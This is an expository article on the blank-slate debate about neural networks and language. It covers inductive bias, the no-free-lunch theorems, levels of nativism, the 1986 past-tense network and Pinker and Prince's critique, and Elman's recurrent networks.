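# The blank-slate debate about neural networks and the biases built into sequence models

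## What it means for a learner to start blank

The blank-slate debate about neural networks concerns how much of what a network learns comes from its training data and how much from its design. *Tabula rasa*, Latin for "blank slate", is an old term for a mind that contains nothing before experience. Rationalist philosophers such as Descartes and Leibniz held that some knowledge does not depend on the senses, while empiricists such as Locke and Hume held that all knowledge comes from them. In the twentieth century, the linguist Noam Chomsky revived the dispute as a scientific question, arguing that children could not learn a language from the speech around them without innate constraints. Connectionism, a research programme that models the mind as a network of simple units joined by adjustable connections, became prominent in the 1980s. To many, it seemed to challenge Chomsky's view, because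 its networks learned parts of language from examples. Whether those networks started blank depends on what "blank" means and on how a network works.

### Units, weights and architecture

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. It consists of many small units. In the description that Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, give for linguists, each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple curve. For inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the output is

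σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ).

The curve σ squeezes any sum into the range between 0 and 1. A unit with inputs 1 and 0 and weights 0.5 and −1 has a sum of 0.5 and an output of about 0.62. If the first weight rises to 2, the same inputs give about 0.88. A single unit can do very little, but designers stack units in layers, each feeding the next, and a large enough stack can in principle approximate any function as closely as one likes.

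The designer chooses the architecture, which consists of the units, how they connect and what operations they perform. The architecture stays fixed, while training sets the weights. Training usually starts from random weights and a collection of examples, each of which pairs an input with the output the designer wants. The network computes an output with its current weights, and the training procedure compares this with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the difference. In the example above, suppose the desired output is 1. The network gave 0.62, so the first weight goes up a little. The second weight doesn't change, because its input was 0 and it had no influence on the result. This procedure is called gradient descent, and it repeats over the whole collection many times.

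A network handles only numbers, so each word must first be converted into a vector, or list of numbers. Most recent networks learn these vectors during training, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. In Linzen and Baroni's illustration, *table* is (1, 2.5, 3) and *desk* is (1.2, 2.5, 2.8), while *dog* is very different at (2.1, −3, 4). A language model is a network that learns to predict the next word of a text. It needs no grammatical labels, because the right answer at every step is the word that actually comes next.

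### Three things "blank" can mean

In the plainest sense, a learner starts blank if its initial weights carry no information about English or anything else in the training data. Setting all the weights to zero meets this condition. Every sum is then zero, and since σ(0) is 0.5, each unit outputs 0.5 for any input. But in a network with several layers, all the units in a layer would receive identical adjustments and remain copies of one another. Designers therefore start with small random weights, which also carry no information about the training data.

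A neural network with random weights is not neutral. Each random draw of the weights makes the network compute some function, and *Neural Redshift: Random Networks are not Random Functions* (2024) found that these functions tend to be simple, even before training. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes this bias as sharp and cites work in which a function's probability falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. If a share p of random draws fits the training examples, then drawing until one fits takes about 1/p attempts on average. For a simple target, p can be large enough that a few attempts suffice, without gradient descent.

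It is unclear how far this carries over to language. Many of the earlier studies used small networks with binary inputs and outputs, or counted a function as simple when it was easy to compress, which may not be what a grammarian means by a simple rule. The lean towards simplicity also depends on the set-up, since pushing the networks towards chaotic behaviour weakens it and makes them generalize worse. Classical learning theory defines simplicity for whole classes of models and proves that it is linked to success on new data. The newer accounts rank individual models by simplicity but, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, lack such a proof. For the blank-slate question, though, observing the lean is enough, because it shows that a network with random weights can still have a definite bias.

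"Blank" can also mean ignorant of the subject matter. Such a learner may have elaborate machinery, as long as none of it is specific to language. Back-propagation, for example, is a training algorithm that contains nothing specific to language or sonar. Ramsey and Stich (1990), in *Connectionism and Three Levels of Nativism*, note that researchers had used it both to turn written text into speech sounds and to tell the sonar echoes of rocks from those of undersea mines.

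Most current disagreement about human learners concerns this kind of blankness. In *Innateness and Language*, Dupre calls the old blank-slate picture incoherent and says that empiricists abandoned it long ago. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, for instance, thinks children have innate systems for recognizing patterns, understanding other people's minds, directing attention and cooperating. He counts as an empiricist because none of these systems is specific to language.

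Taken literally, a blank slate has no leanings. A learner that was blank in this sense would have no inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit its data equally well. Such a learner could not generalize, as a small example shows.

### Four examples and too many rules

Suppose a learner sees four strings of letters, each paired with an answer: aabaa gives b, bbabb gives a, aaaaa gives a and bbbbb gives b. *What They Do When in Doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) used this family of strings to test trained networks. The rule "copy the middle letter" fits all four examples. So does "copy the third letter", since the third letter of a five-letter string is the middle one. A less natural rule, "answer b if the number of b's is odd, and a otherwise", also fits. The three rules give different answers for some new strings.

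| Rule | Four training strings | aaabaaa | abaaa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the middle letter | all correct | b | a |
| Copy the third letter | all correct | a | a |
| Answer b if the b's are odd in number | all correct | b | b |

The four examples do not determine the answer for aaabaaa. A learner that answers either a or b has gone beyond them, and something other than the examples led it to choose one over the other.

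A learner that tries to stay neutral by giving every rule that fits its examples an equal vote cannot classify any string it has not seen. There are 32 strings of five letters, and the examples fix the answer for four of them. Each of the other 28 could be a or b, so 2²⁸, or about 268 million, complete sets of answers agree with the examples. For any unseen string, exactly half of those sets assign a and half assign b, so the vote is tied. Tom Mitchell's 1980 paper *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* established the general point that a learner with no ground for choice beyond consistency with its examples can classify only those examples. More data do not help much. A fifth, longer example, aaabaaa gives b, would eliminate "copy the third letter" but leave every other unseen string tied.

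Nelson Goodman posed a philosophical form of this problem, the "new riddle of induction". He invented a colour word, *grue*, for things that are green and have been observed before now, or are blue and have not. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the next one should be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the riddle establishes that learning by induction requires distinguishing predicates that one may project onto new cases from those that one may not.

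David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, show that if all possible problems count equally, every learning algorithm performs equally well on average on cases outside its training data. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version small enough to check by hand. Someone eats a bowl of oatmeal on three successive mornings and predicts each time, from the earlier mornings alone, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible ways of predicting, because a method has to give one of two answers for each of the seven pasts it might face. Every method makes no errors in exactly one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three others and three errors in the last. Its average error rate is therefore (0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1)/8, which is one half, the same as for random guessing.

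Wolpert has at times written that no learning method is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that counting all histories equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the past then carries no information about the future. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, also denies that the theorems are a reason to make this assumption. He uses the uniform average as a tool, and concludes that an algorithm performs well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the problems it is actually used on. He applies this even to cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back some data and choosing whichever method predicts them best. Unless one assumes something about the problems, this has no formal advantage over choosing the method that predicts them worst.

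Both sides accept that any fixed procedure for drawing conclusions from data has a bias that suits some problems and not others, so their disagreement is narrower than it looks and hardly matters for the blank-slate question. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that the user chooses, and that the bias comes from the model. One can then justify the algorithm relative to the model. For neural networks, this suggests treating gradient descent as the generic procedure and the architecture as a large part of the choice of model, though the evidence on random weights shows that the initial weights matter too.

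Researchers can also use ambiguous data to measure a learner's biases. If the training examples don't favour any one generalization and a learner consistently settles on the same one, the preference must have come from the learner. Kharitonov and Chaabouni compare the method to asking what f(4) is, given that f(3) is 6. Someone who answers 8 doubled, someone who answers 7 added three, and someone who answers 6 assumed that f is constant.

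### What generative linguists hold to be innate

Generative linguists, who work in Chomsky's tradition, posit a universal grammar, which is a much more specific claim than that children have biases. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) describes universal grammar as an innate language faculty that limits which human languages are possible. One of its best-known principles is structure dependence, which means that grammatical rules apply to phrases and the way they nest, never to word order alone.

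The standard example is the English yes-no question. *The man is tall* becomes *Is the man tall?*, which fits both "move the first auxiliary verb to the front" and "move the auxiliary of the main clause to the front". The two rules give different results for *The man who is tall is in the room*. Moving the first auxiliary yields *Is the man who tall is in the room?*, an error that children do not make even though, according to Chomsky, they may rarely or never hear the sentences that would show them which rule is correct.

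This is the same problem as the letter-string puzzle. "Move the first auxiliary" is a rule about position, like "copy the third letter", and simple questions fit both this rule and the rule about structure.

Such cases are the basis of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Ramsey and Stich list three ways in which the child's evidence is poor. Children hear a small sample of the sentences they will later understand, what they hear includes slips, fragments and some nonsense, and hardly anyone tells them which complicated sentences are ungrammatical or which are paraphrases of each other. In Dupre's reconstruction, the argument starts with a fact about the language that adults demonstrably know. It then claims that children could not learn this fact from the evidence available to them with only the general-purpose learning abilities one may credit them with, so something innate must make up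 the difference. The argument reaches linguistic nativism only with the further premise that this innate contribution is specific to language.

A critic can attack any step of the argument. Adults may not know quite what linguists say they know, children may hear more than linguists suppose, general learning may be stronger than it looks, or the innate contribution may be real but also serve abilities other than language. One version of the argument is harder to answer by claiming that children hear more. English speakers can ask *What will Selim sell?* but reject *What will Selim sell and his bike?* If children learn only from acceptable sentences, as is usually assumed, no amount of listening would show them that the second question is impossible.

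How simple a rule is depends on the machinery that has to carry it out. "The third letter" is a simple idea for a device that counts easily, but it may be out of reach for one that cannot count. This matters for the argument about how questions are formed. Chomsky considered the first-auxiliary rule "simpler and more elementary" because it seems to need only the ability to keep track of words in sequence. On this view, a general-purpose learner should have chosen that rule and made the mistakes that go with it. Training a particular network can show which rule it learns more easily.

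### Which nativism a network could threaten

Ramsey and Stich asked what a successful connectionist model of language learning would prove. They distinguished three conclusions that people had drawn from the poverty of the stimulus, each stronger than the last.

Minimal nativism is the view that children approach language with a learning mechanism strongly biased towards some grammars and against others. It does not specify the nature of the bias. Empiricists can comfortably accept this view, and Ramsey and Stich quote the philosopher W. V. Quine, who described the empiricist as "cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms of learning readiness".

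Anti-empiricism is the further claim that the bias is not of a kind that empiricists can allow. To test this, Chomsky compares the child with a competent scientist who receives the same sentences and has to work out the grammar. She may analyse the data however she likes and may favour simple hypotheses. She may not learn to speak the language, because she could then consult a speaker's intuitions, which the child does not have. Along with the right grammar, she will come up with wrong ones that are just as simple and fit the data just as well. Ramsey and Stich take an example from the linguists Norbert Hornstein and David Lightfoot. After *She told me three funny stories*, the words *I didn't like the one about Max* can refer to the story about Max or to the funny story about Max. One candidate grammar allows both readings and a comparable rival allows only the first, and few children can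 have met evidence that decides between them. If children reliably end up with the right grammar where the scientist would be unable to choose, they have something she lacks.

Rationalism, in Ramsey and Stich's usage, is the further claim that this something is a set of constraints specific to language. This level corresponds to universal grammar.

If someone built a network that, given the sentences a child hears, came to judge new sentences much as the child does, Chomsky's own arguments would be in trouble at all three levels. They assume that the learner ends up with a stored system of symbolic rules, and a network has nothing that looks like one. The conclusions would hold up better than the arguments, and minimal nativism would be unaffected. Indefinitely many networks would give the same results for the sentences in the data but different results for other sentences, so a procedure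 that finds a good network must be strongly biased towards it. Ramsey and Stich consider this argument "entirely conclusive", and given the count of letter rules above, it is hard to see how they could be wrong.

Anti-empiricism would become an open question. To defend it, someone would have to find pairs of networks that are equally simple and agree on what children hear but differ on what children don't hear, and in 1990 nobody had looked. The later work on random weights is only loosely relevant. If a network turned out to be biased toward the kind of simplicity that guides scientists, an empiricist could cite it as support, but a scientist may not consider a function simple just because it compresses well. Some would also call any device that uses back-propagation empiricist because the method descends from older theories of conditioning, regardless of what the device can do that a scientist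 cannot. Ramsey and Stich regard that as a dispute about terminology.

That leaves rationalism as the only doctrine that a successful network could threaten. To do so, the network must succeed without an architecture, preliminary tuning or learning algorithm made for language, and much the same network should be able to master quite different tasks. If the only networks that learn as children do turn out to need language-specific parts, they would support rationalism. Even a fully general network would show only that the task can be learned without language-specific constraints, not that children lack them.

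The meanings of "blank" correspond to the levels. Zero or random weights are compatible with all three doctrines. A network that started without any knowledge of language and succeeded would count against rationalism. A network without any bias would refute minimal nativism, but no such network can exist.

### Baroni's claim

By the late 2010s, networks that processed language had parts that those of 1990 mostly lacked. Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, singles out three. Gates are learned values between 0 and 1 that control how much information a network keeps, adds or passes on. An encoder-decoder network has one part that reads the input and another that produces the output. Attention takes a weighted average of stored vectors, so the network can use an earlier word directly without having to carry it along. Baroni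 calls these "strong structural priors" (a prior here means an inductive bias) and concludes that networks equipped with them are not blank slates, although people had often treated networks that way in the early debates on connectionism. He adds that their biases are "rather different from those assumed to shape human linguistic competence".

A year later Linzen and Baroni contrasted standard neural networks with the learner that generative linguists propose. That learner is restricted to operations defined over syntactic structure, such as Merge, which joins two elements into a larger unit and can then apply to the result. Standard networks lack this restriction but have other biases. Recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, favor processing from left to right, while gates and attention favor storing items and retrieving them by their content. Linzen and Baroni therefore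 argue that if a network matches human performance on a syntactic task, the result shows that a built-in restriction to Merge is unnecessary for that ability, but does not show that data alone were sufficient. The architecture also contributed, and as of 2020 nobody knew which parts of it were essential.

Some parts of Baroni's claim are more secure than others. These networks certainly have some bias, because every learner that generalizes has one. Whether gates, separate modules and attention are *strong* biases is an empirical question. If they are, adding or removing one while holding the training data constant should change which generalization a network learns, but the random starting weights or the amount of data could matter more. The claim that these biases differ from human ones is the least certain. Baroni infers it from the fact that no one built trees or phrases into the design,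 but a design without trees may still make rules about phrases easier to learn than rules about word order. Finding out requires training a network on examples that fit both kinds of rule and then giving it a test like aaabaaa.

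## The 1986 past-tense network: blank weights and a designed word code

The early debate over connectionism and language centred on a network that turned English verbs into the past tense. Children learning English often use *went* and *came* correctly at first, later say *goed* or *camed*, and eventually return to the correct forms while adding *-ed* to new verbs. Psychologists took the errors as evidence that children had learned a rule, since adults don't say *goed*. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland tried to reproduce this sequence with a network that contained no stored rule. They compared language to a honeycomb. A rule can describe its regular cells, but the cells form from balls of wax pressing against one another, without the rule being stated anywhere in the process.

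### One layer of adjustable connections

The network has 460 input units for the stem of a verb and 460 output units for its past tense. Every input unit connects to every output unit, which makes 211,600 connections. Each unit is either on or off. An output unit adds up the weights on its connections from the input units that are on. If the sum is s, the unit turns on with probability

p = σ((s − θ)/T),

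where σ is the same curve as before, with values between 0 and 1. The threshold θ is a number that training adjusts along with the weights. T, which stays at 200, controls how random the units are.

During training, the network receives a stem together with its correct past tense. If an output unit is in the right state, nothing changes. If it is off and should be on, every weight to it from an active input unit goes up by 1 and its threshold goes down by 1. If it is on and should be off, those weights go down by 1 and the threshold goes up by 1.

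Suppose a stem turns on 100 input units while all the weights and the threshold are still 0. The sum is 0, so the output unit has an even chance of turning on. If it stays off when it should have turned on, the learning procedure raises the weights from those 100 inputs to 1 and lowers the threshold to −1. The other 360 weights leading to that unit stay at 0. The next time the same stem appears, the sum is 100 and the unit turns on with probability σ(101/200), or about 0.62. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist who built some of the first neural networks, devised this procedure in the late 1950s.

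### Coding a word without an order

A word is a sequence of sounds, but a set of on-off units has no order. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore borrowed a scheme that breaks a word into overlapping triples of sounds, with # marking the word's edges. *Strip* becomes #st, str, tri, rip and ip#. The overlaps are enough to put *strip* back together from these triples in any order.

With 35 speech sounds, giving each triple its own unit would have required more than 40,000 units in each layer and about two billion connections, and would have prevented some obvious generalizations. *On Language and Connectionism*, Pinker and Prince's 1988 paper and the most detailed critique of the network, illustrates the second problem with an example from the linguist Morris Halle. English speakers who pronounce the last sound of *Bach* as Germans do would give the verb *to Bach* a past tense ending in *t*, not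 *d*, although no English verb ends in that sound. They treat this sound like the last sounds of *pass* and *walk*, which are also voiceless (made without vibrating the vocal cords). A unit for a triple containing the unfamiliar sound would never have been on during training, so its weights would still be 0.

Rumelhart and McClelland solved both problems by describing each sound with phonetic features, such as whether it is a vowel, whether it is voiced and where in the mouth the speaker makes it. Each unit stood for three features, one from each of three neighbouring sounds. The middle triple of *came* turned on 16 units, including "interrupted consonant, vowel, interrupted consonant" and "back, vowel, front". Rumelhart and McClelland kept 460 of the 1,210 possible combinations, mainly by dropping those whose outer two features were of different kinds. They also blurred the code so that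 learning would spread to similar words. When a unit came on, others that shared its middle feature and one of its outer features usually did too.

The output units rarely spelled out a word exactly, so a separate decoding procedure let candidate words compete to account for the units that were on. In most tests the designers supplied the candidates, such as *gave*, *give*, *gived* and *gaved*. They let the network produce its own answers only for verbs it had not seen, because they estimated that doing so throughout training would have taken over three years of computer time.

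### Results on old and new verbs

The 506 verbs came from a list of word frequencies in English.

| Verbs | Regular | Irregular | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 most frequent | 2 | 8 | training, rounds 1 to 200 |
| 410 of medium frequency | 334 | 76 | training, rounds 11 to 200 |
| 86 of low frequency | 72 | 14 | withheld for testing |

The network's accuracy on the eight frequent irregular verbs rose during the first ten rounds and fell sharply when the 410 new verbs were added. Until about round 30, the network produced forms like *gived* more strongly than the correct ones. The correct forms then recovered, and by round 200 it made almost no errors on the 420 training verbs. Like preschoolers, it also tended to leave verbs ending in *t* or *d* unchanged, although this pattern had played no part in its design.

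On the withheld verbs, the network set more than 90% of the output features correctly, but it did less well at producing whole words. For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, it produced the correct past tense and no other strong candidate. For another 12, it produced both the correct form and a wrong one, such as *membled* beside *mailed*. It produced only wrong forms for six verbs and no strong candidate for another six, including *jump* and *soak*. Rumelhart and McClelland emphasized that the correct form was among the candidates for 60 of the 66 verbs that had any. Pinker and Prince counted a verb as a failure unless the correct form was the only strong candidate, which gives 24 failures out of 72. They attributed these failures to the network's inability to represent "any stem". A rule can add an ending to a stem whatever its sounds, but the network can only use connections from features that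 appeared in training.

### What was blank and what was not

The weights started at zero, so they carried no information about English. Pinker and Prince call an untrained network of this type a "tabula rasa". Starting at zero would cause problems in a network with several layers, but it causes none here because each output unit has its own correct answer and the units soon diverge.

However, the network's designers had given it a code made for speech, so it was not blank about language. Pinker and Prince describe the code as an "innate feature space". The blurring also reflected ideas about language. It preserved the middle feature and one neighbour, never the outer two alone, which suits languages because a sound usually affects the one next to it. By Ramsey and Stich's standard, this network does not threaten the view that children have language-specific constraints, because it has parts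 made for language. A defender could reply that the features stand in for what children have already learned by listening and speaking. That may be so, but the network is no evidence for this, since its designers fixed the features before training.

The designers also supplied the pairs of stems and past tenses, whereas a child has to discover that *went* belongs with *go*. This difference matters for explaining errors like *ated*, which the network produces by mixing *ate* and *eated*. Pinker and Prince argue that children instead mistake *ate* for a stem and add the usual ending. Children also say *wenting*, which no mixture of past tenses would produce. In an experiment by the psychologist Stan Kuczaj, errors like *ated* almost disappeared when children heard the correct stem first. The network always receives the correct stem, so it cannot reproduce the confusion that seems to be the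 main cause of these errors.

### How the training schedule produced the dip

Rumelhart and McClelland used a network with only eight input and eight output units to explain the drop in accuracy. Each input turned on one unit from 1, 2 and 3, one from 4, 5 and 6, and either 7 or 8. The correct output kept the first two and swapped 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 became 2-5-7. The only exception among the 18 possible inputs was 1-4-7, which stayed the same. They first trained the network on this exception and one regular example, 20 times each, and it learned to set each output unit correctly about 90% of the time. They then trained it on all 18. After ten rounds it wrongly turned 1-4-7 into 1-4-8, and after 40 it still made errors on units 7 and 8 more than half the time. By round 500 it was almost always right.

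The network uses the same connections for regular and irregular verbs. When many regular verbs are added to the training set at once, their errors shift the shared weights towards the regular pattern and outweigh the few adjustments that the irregular verbs cause. The learning rule changes weights only after an error, so once the network gets nearly all the regular verbs right, they cause few further changes, and errors on the irregular verbs can reshape the weights.

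The training schedule sharply increased the proportion of regular verbs given to the verb network, from 20% of the first ten verbs to 80% of the full set of 420. Rumelhart and McClelland conceded that this transition was too abrupt. They defended it by arguing that children learn the past tense only of verbs they already know well, and that a child's vocabulary grows explosively at some point.

Pinker and Prince checked this against speech records from three children whom the psychologist Roger Brown had followed. About half the children's verbs were regular at every stage, with no consistent rise in that share before the errors began. Children also never go through a stage when irregular plurals dominate, because frequent English nouns are overwhelmingly regular. Yet one of the three children, Adam, used *feet* nine times over more than a year before he first said *foots*. The speech samples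 were small, but they contradict the change in vocabulary that the simulation needed. The shared weights made interference possible, but the designers' schedule determined when it happened and made it severe.

A dip in accuracy on irregular verbs would not be unique to networks. Pinker and Prince sketched a learner that stores explicit candidate rules, strengthens each one whenever a verb fits it, and lets the rules compete. As the learner meets more regular verbs, the regular rule can overtake a correct irregular form, much as the regular pattern does in the network.

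### Words it could not tell apart and rules it learned too easily

Some pairs of words have the same code. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *albal* means "straight" and *albalbal* means "ramrod straight". Both words contain the triples #al, alb, lba, bal and al#, and the code doesn't count repeats, because a unit is simply on if its triple occurs. No amount of training could give these words different past tenses. None of the English verbs in the simulation shared a code, so the objection applies to the code as a general theory of words, not to the English results.

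The code also makes some similar words look unrelated. *Slit* and *silt* share no triples of sounds, although neighbouring sounds often swap as languages change, as when English *brid* became *bird*. The feature version helps a little, but by its measure *brid* is no closer to *bird* than to *bald*.

Homophones are a problem for any code based on sound alone. *Ring* and *wring* turn on the same input units, but their past tenses are *rang* and *wrung*. Since the output units are partly random, the network could produce each form some of the time, but it could not match the form to the verb. Adding units for meaning would separate the two verbs, but Pinker and Prince object that meaning is a poor guide to the past tense. *Hit*, *strike* and *slap* have similar meanings but form the past tense in three different ways, while *stand* and *understand* differ in meaning but form it the same way.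 A network with access to every aspect of meaning could also learn rules based on distinctions that no language marks on its verbs. They argue that the relevant difference is simply that *ring* and *wring* are different words, which nothing in the network represents.

The objection that bears most directly on universal grammar is that the network learns some rules too easily. No known language forms a tense by reversing the verb, so that *pit* becomes *tip*. In the network, reversal means replacing each triple ABC with CBA. Pinker and Prince point out that if each triple is a single unit and weights run from 0 to 1, this takes a weight of 1 from ABC to CBA and zeros on ABC's other 459 connections. Copying the word unchanged takes a weight of 1 from ABC to ABC and zeros on the rest. If all weights start at zero, the two rules are equally easy to learn. Yet English regular verbs keep the stem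 and add an ending, and languages everywhere tend to preserve stems.

Pinker and Prince infer that people cannot mentally represent reversal from its absence in languages. This inference may be wrong, since a rule could be absent for historical reasons, and they cite no experiment in which people tried to learn reversal. Their claim about the network is much better supported because it follows from how the units are connected. The network is biased towards rules that can be stated over triples of neighbouring sounds, but within that large class it does not favour the rules found in languages.

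### Hidden layers and other word codes

Rumelhart and McClelland had anticipated some of the criticism. They claimed only that their code was sufficient for the past tenses of the 500 most frequent English verbs, and they noted that children are imperfect too. In a 1958 study by the psychologist Jean Berko, young schoolchildren gave invented verbs a regular past tense only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince replied that such tests underestimate children, and that any adult can produce the past tense of *soak*.

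Later connectionists added a hidden layer, a set of units between the input and the output. Pater (2018), in *Generative linguistics and neural networks at 60*, illustrates the benefit with a network that must respond to objects that are black or star-shaped, but not both. A single layer of connections cannot do this. The output unit must stay off when neither feature is present, so its threshold cannot be below zero. Each feature alone must push the sum above the threshold, so the two together push it higher still. A hidden layer can include one unit that comes on for either feature and another that comes on only for both. If the first has a weight of 0.6 to the output and the second a weight of −0.3, a black star gives 0.3, any other black object or star gives 0.6, and an object that is neither gives 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the output comes on only for objects with exactly one of the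 two features.

Rosenblatt's procedure cannot train hidden units, but back-propagation can. The designers of the 1986 network had to list useful combinations of features in advance, one for each input unit. With a hidden layer, training can find some of these combinations, so fewer need to be built into the word code.

Connectionists soon trained networks of this kind on invented verbs. Some had past tenses unrelated to their stems, like *went*, while others stayed unchanged, changed a vowel or took a suffix. The experimenters varied how many verbs followed each pattern and how often each verb appeared. Accuracy on some irregular verbs dipped and recovered even when the vocabulary stayed the same throughout training. This partly answers the objection about the schedule, because competition among verbs can produce errors without a sudden influx of new ones. But the errors still depended on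 the mixture of verbs, which the experimenters chose.

Designers also replaced the unordered triples with a separate group of units for each position in the word. Given enough positions, *albal* and *albalbal* have different codes, which answers this objection. The new code has its own bias. Connections that add an ending after the third sound don't add it to a word with five sounds, unless the designer lines words up by their last sound. Lining them up that way favours languages that put their inflections at the end. Rumelhart and McClelland had counted it as an advantage that their triples didn't fix where the inflection goes.

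Performance on new verbs improved as well. In the 1990s, a program that learned explicit rules beat the existing networks on verbs it had not seen, and a redesigned network then beat that program. Researchers returned to the task in 2018 with encoder-decoder networks. These results weaken the claim that networks cannot generalize the regular past tense, but they don't vindicate the 1986 design, since the later networks had different architectures and word codes.

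The two sides disagreed about the facts of homophones as well as how to model them. Units for meaning let a network separate *ring* from *wring*, but they also make the past tense depend partly on meaning. In a later defence of networks, McClelland and Patterson argue that people's use of the past tense does depend partly on meaning. They take the theory of symbolic rules to predict that children acquire the regular past tense suddenly and apply it regardless of a verb's sound or meaning. They argue that children instead acquire it gradually, and that both sound and meaning affect its use. If they are right, some sensitivity to meaning supports the networks, though it must be weak, because *hit*, *strike* and *slap* have similar meanings but form their past tenses differently. Gradual learning is weaker evidence, because the rules in Pinker and Prince's sketch also gain strength gradually.

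Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won the debate, but they concluded that the network's central ideas had shifted language research towards the role of statistical patterns in learning.

Adding hidden layers or position codes does not answer the objection about reversal. Reversing a word of a given length requires the same patterns as copying it, but with the output units relabelled so that the unit for the last sound does what the unit for the first sound did. If every hidden unit connects to every output unit and all the starting weights come from the same random source, training does not favour either labelling. Researchers have since tested much newer networks on unnatural languages, but for these early networks the conclusion follows from how they are wired.

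To make copying easier, a designer would have to treat some connections differently from the start. Pinker and Prince considered setting the initial weights to copy the stem, so that the network would need extra training to depart from it. They objected that nothing about the units themselves would justify this choice, and that it would bring in a principle from the theory of rules. Their objection is serious for anyone who wants networks to replace that theory. But if the question is what a learner needs to have built in, these initial weights would simply be a useful inductive bias that zero weights do not provide.

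## Elman's recurrent network and the dispute over innateness

The past-tense network took in a whole verb at once, through a code its designers had made for speech. In the late 1980s Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, built a network that took in language piece by piece, as listeners do. It read one word at a time and was trained to predict the next. It had no phonetic features or grammatical labels, so it came much closer than the past-tense network to a learner that starts with no knowledge of language.

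### A network that carries its own past

Elman's simple recurrent network has input units, hidden units and output units. It also has context units, which hold a copy of the hidden units' values from the previous step. If xₜ is the vector for the current word and hₜ is the list of hidden values, then

hₜ = σ(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

yₜ = σ(Vhₜ + c),

where σ is the usual curve, applied to each sum separately. W, U and V contain the weights from the input units, from the context units and to the output units. The constants b and c do the work of thresholds, and training adjusts them too. The output yₜ is the network's prediction of the next word.

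A network with a single hidden unit shows how an earlier input affects later hidden values. In this example, the input weight is 2, the context weight is 1, the constant is −1, and the unit starts at 0. If the first input is 1 and the later ones are 0, the hidden value goes from 0.73 to 0.43 to 0.36. If the first input is also 0, it goes from 0.27 to 0.32 to 0.34. The two sequences differ by 0.46 after one step, 0.11 after two and 0.02 after three. Other weights can preserve the difference for longer, but the network has to learn them in training.

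The equations contain two biases, neither specific to language. Recent inputs affect the hidden values more easily than distant ones. The network also uses the same weights at every step, so what it learns about a word early in a sentence can carry over to the same word later. The position codes that designers tried for the past tense lacked this property.

Elman trained the network with back-propagation but treated the context values as ordinary inputs, so the procedure did not trace errors back through earlier steps. Training therefore did not directly reward the network for storing a word that would matter five words later, and the network tended to keep such information only if it was also useful at the steps in between.

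### Word classes and agreement

In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Elman gave a network a stream of letters with no spaces between words. Its prediction error was high at the first letter of a word and fell over the rest of the word, so peaks in the error marked many word boundaries. Ramsey and Stich, who knew the work from an earlier report, point out that people had often claimed the ability to find these boundaries was largely innate.

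A larger simulation used 29 words in 10,000 sentences of two or three words each. Every word had its own input unit, so the code for *dog* was no more like the code for *cat* than like the code for *eat*. After training, Elman averaged the hidden values that each word produced and grouped the words by similarity. Nouns and verbs formed separate groups. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate things, and the animate ones into people and animals. The verbs divided according to whether they took an object. Since the input codes had nothing in common, the similarities came from the contexts in which the words appeared.

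Elman had generated the sentences from templates, such as a human noun followed by a verb of eating and a noun for food. The templates therefore already contained the word classes, and the network recovered them from word order. Speech to children is far less tidy, but Bates and Elman (2002), in *Connectionism and the Study of Change*, cite analyses of such speech as evidence that its patterns of word co-occurrence are also enough to reveal categories like noun and verb. If so, these categories are poor examples of something that must be innate.

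In a 1991 paper, Elman turned to agreement between subjects and verbs. He trained a network on a small artificial grammar with singular and plural nouns, verbs that agreed with them, and relative clauses that could contain further relative clauses. In *boys who Mary chases feed cats*, the verb *feed* agrees with *boys*, although the nearest noun before it is the singular *Mary*. A learner that used only neighbouring words would predict *feeds*. The trained network gave high values to plural verbs in this position, and its predictions were generally close to the true probabilities under the grammar. Elman found that the network's hidden values followed separate paths for sentences with singular and plural subjects, which preserved the difference while the network processed the relative clause.

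The network had no stored rule or tree, but it had learned something that served the purpose of both for these sentences. However, Elman had trained it in stages, starting with simple sentences, rather than on a random mixture.

### Starting small

Elman studied the effect of these stages in a 1993 paper subtitled *The importance of starting small*. The network failed to learn the grammar when trained on the full mixture of simple and complex sentences from the outset, but succeeded when trained on only simple sentences at first, with the share of complex ones rising gradually. In *Innateness and Emergentism*, Bates, Elman and colleagues (1998) acknowledge an obvious problem with this as a model of children, who hear at least some embedded sentences from the beginning.

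Elman therefore kept the full mixture and restricted the network's memory instead. In the first phase, which was the longest, he reset the context values to a neutral value after every third or fourth word. The interval then grew to four or five words, then five or six, then six or seven, and in the final phase he stopped resetting them. With this schedule, the network learned the grammar it had failed to learn with a full memory.

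A short memory filters the input. Complex sentences are still present, but the network cannot connect a subject with a verb seven words away, so it learns from short sentences and fragments. It can pick up word classes and agreement between neighbouring words, which later help it follow longer sentences. In *Minimal Rationalism*, the philosopher Andy Clark illustrates the general problem with a landscape in which each position is one setting of the weights and height is error. Gradient descent only moves downhill, so from some starting points it gets stuck in a shallow dip. Early training on easy material can move the network to a position from which it can reach a deeper valley.

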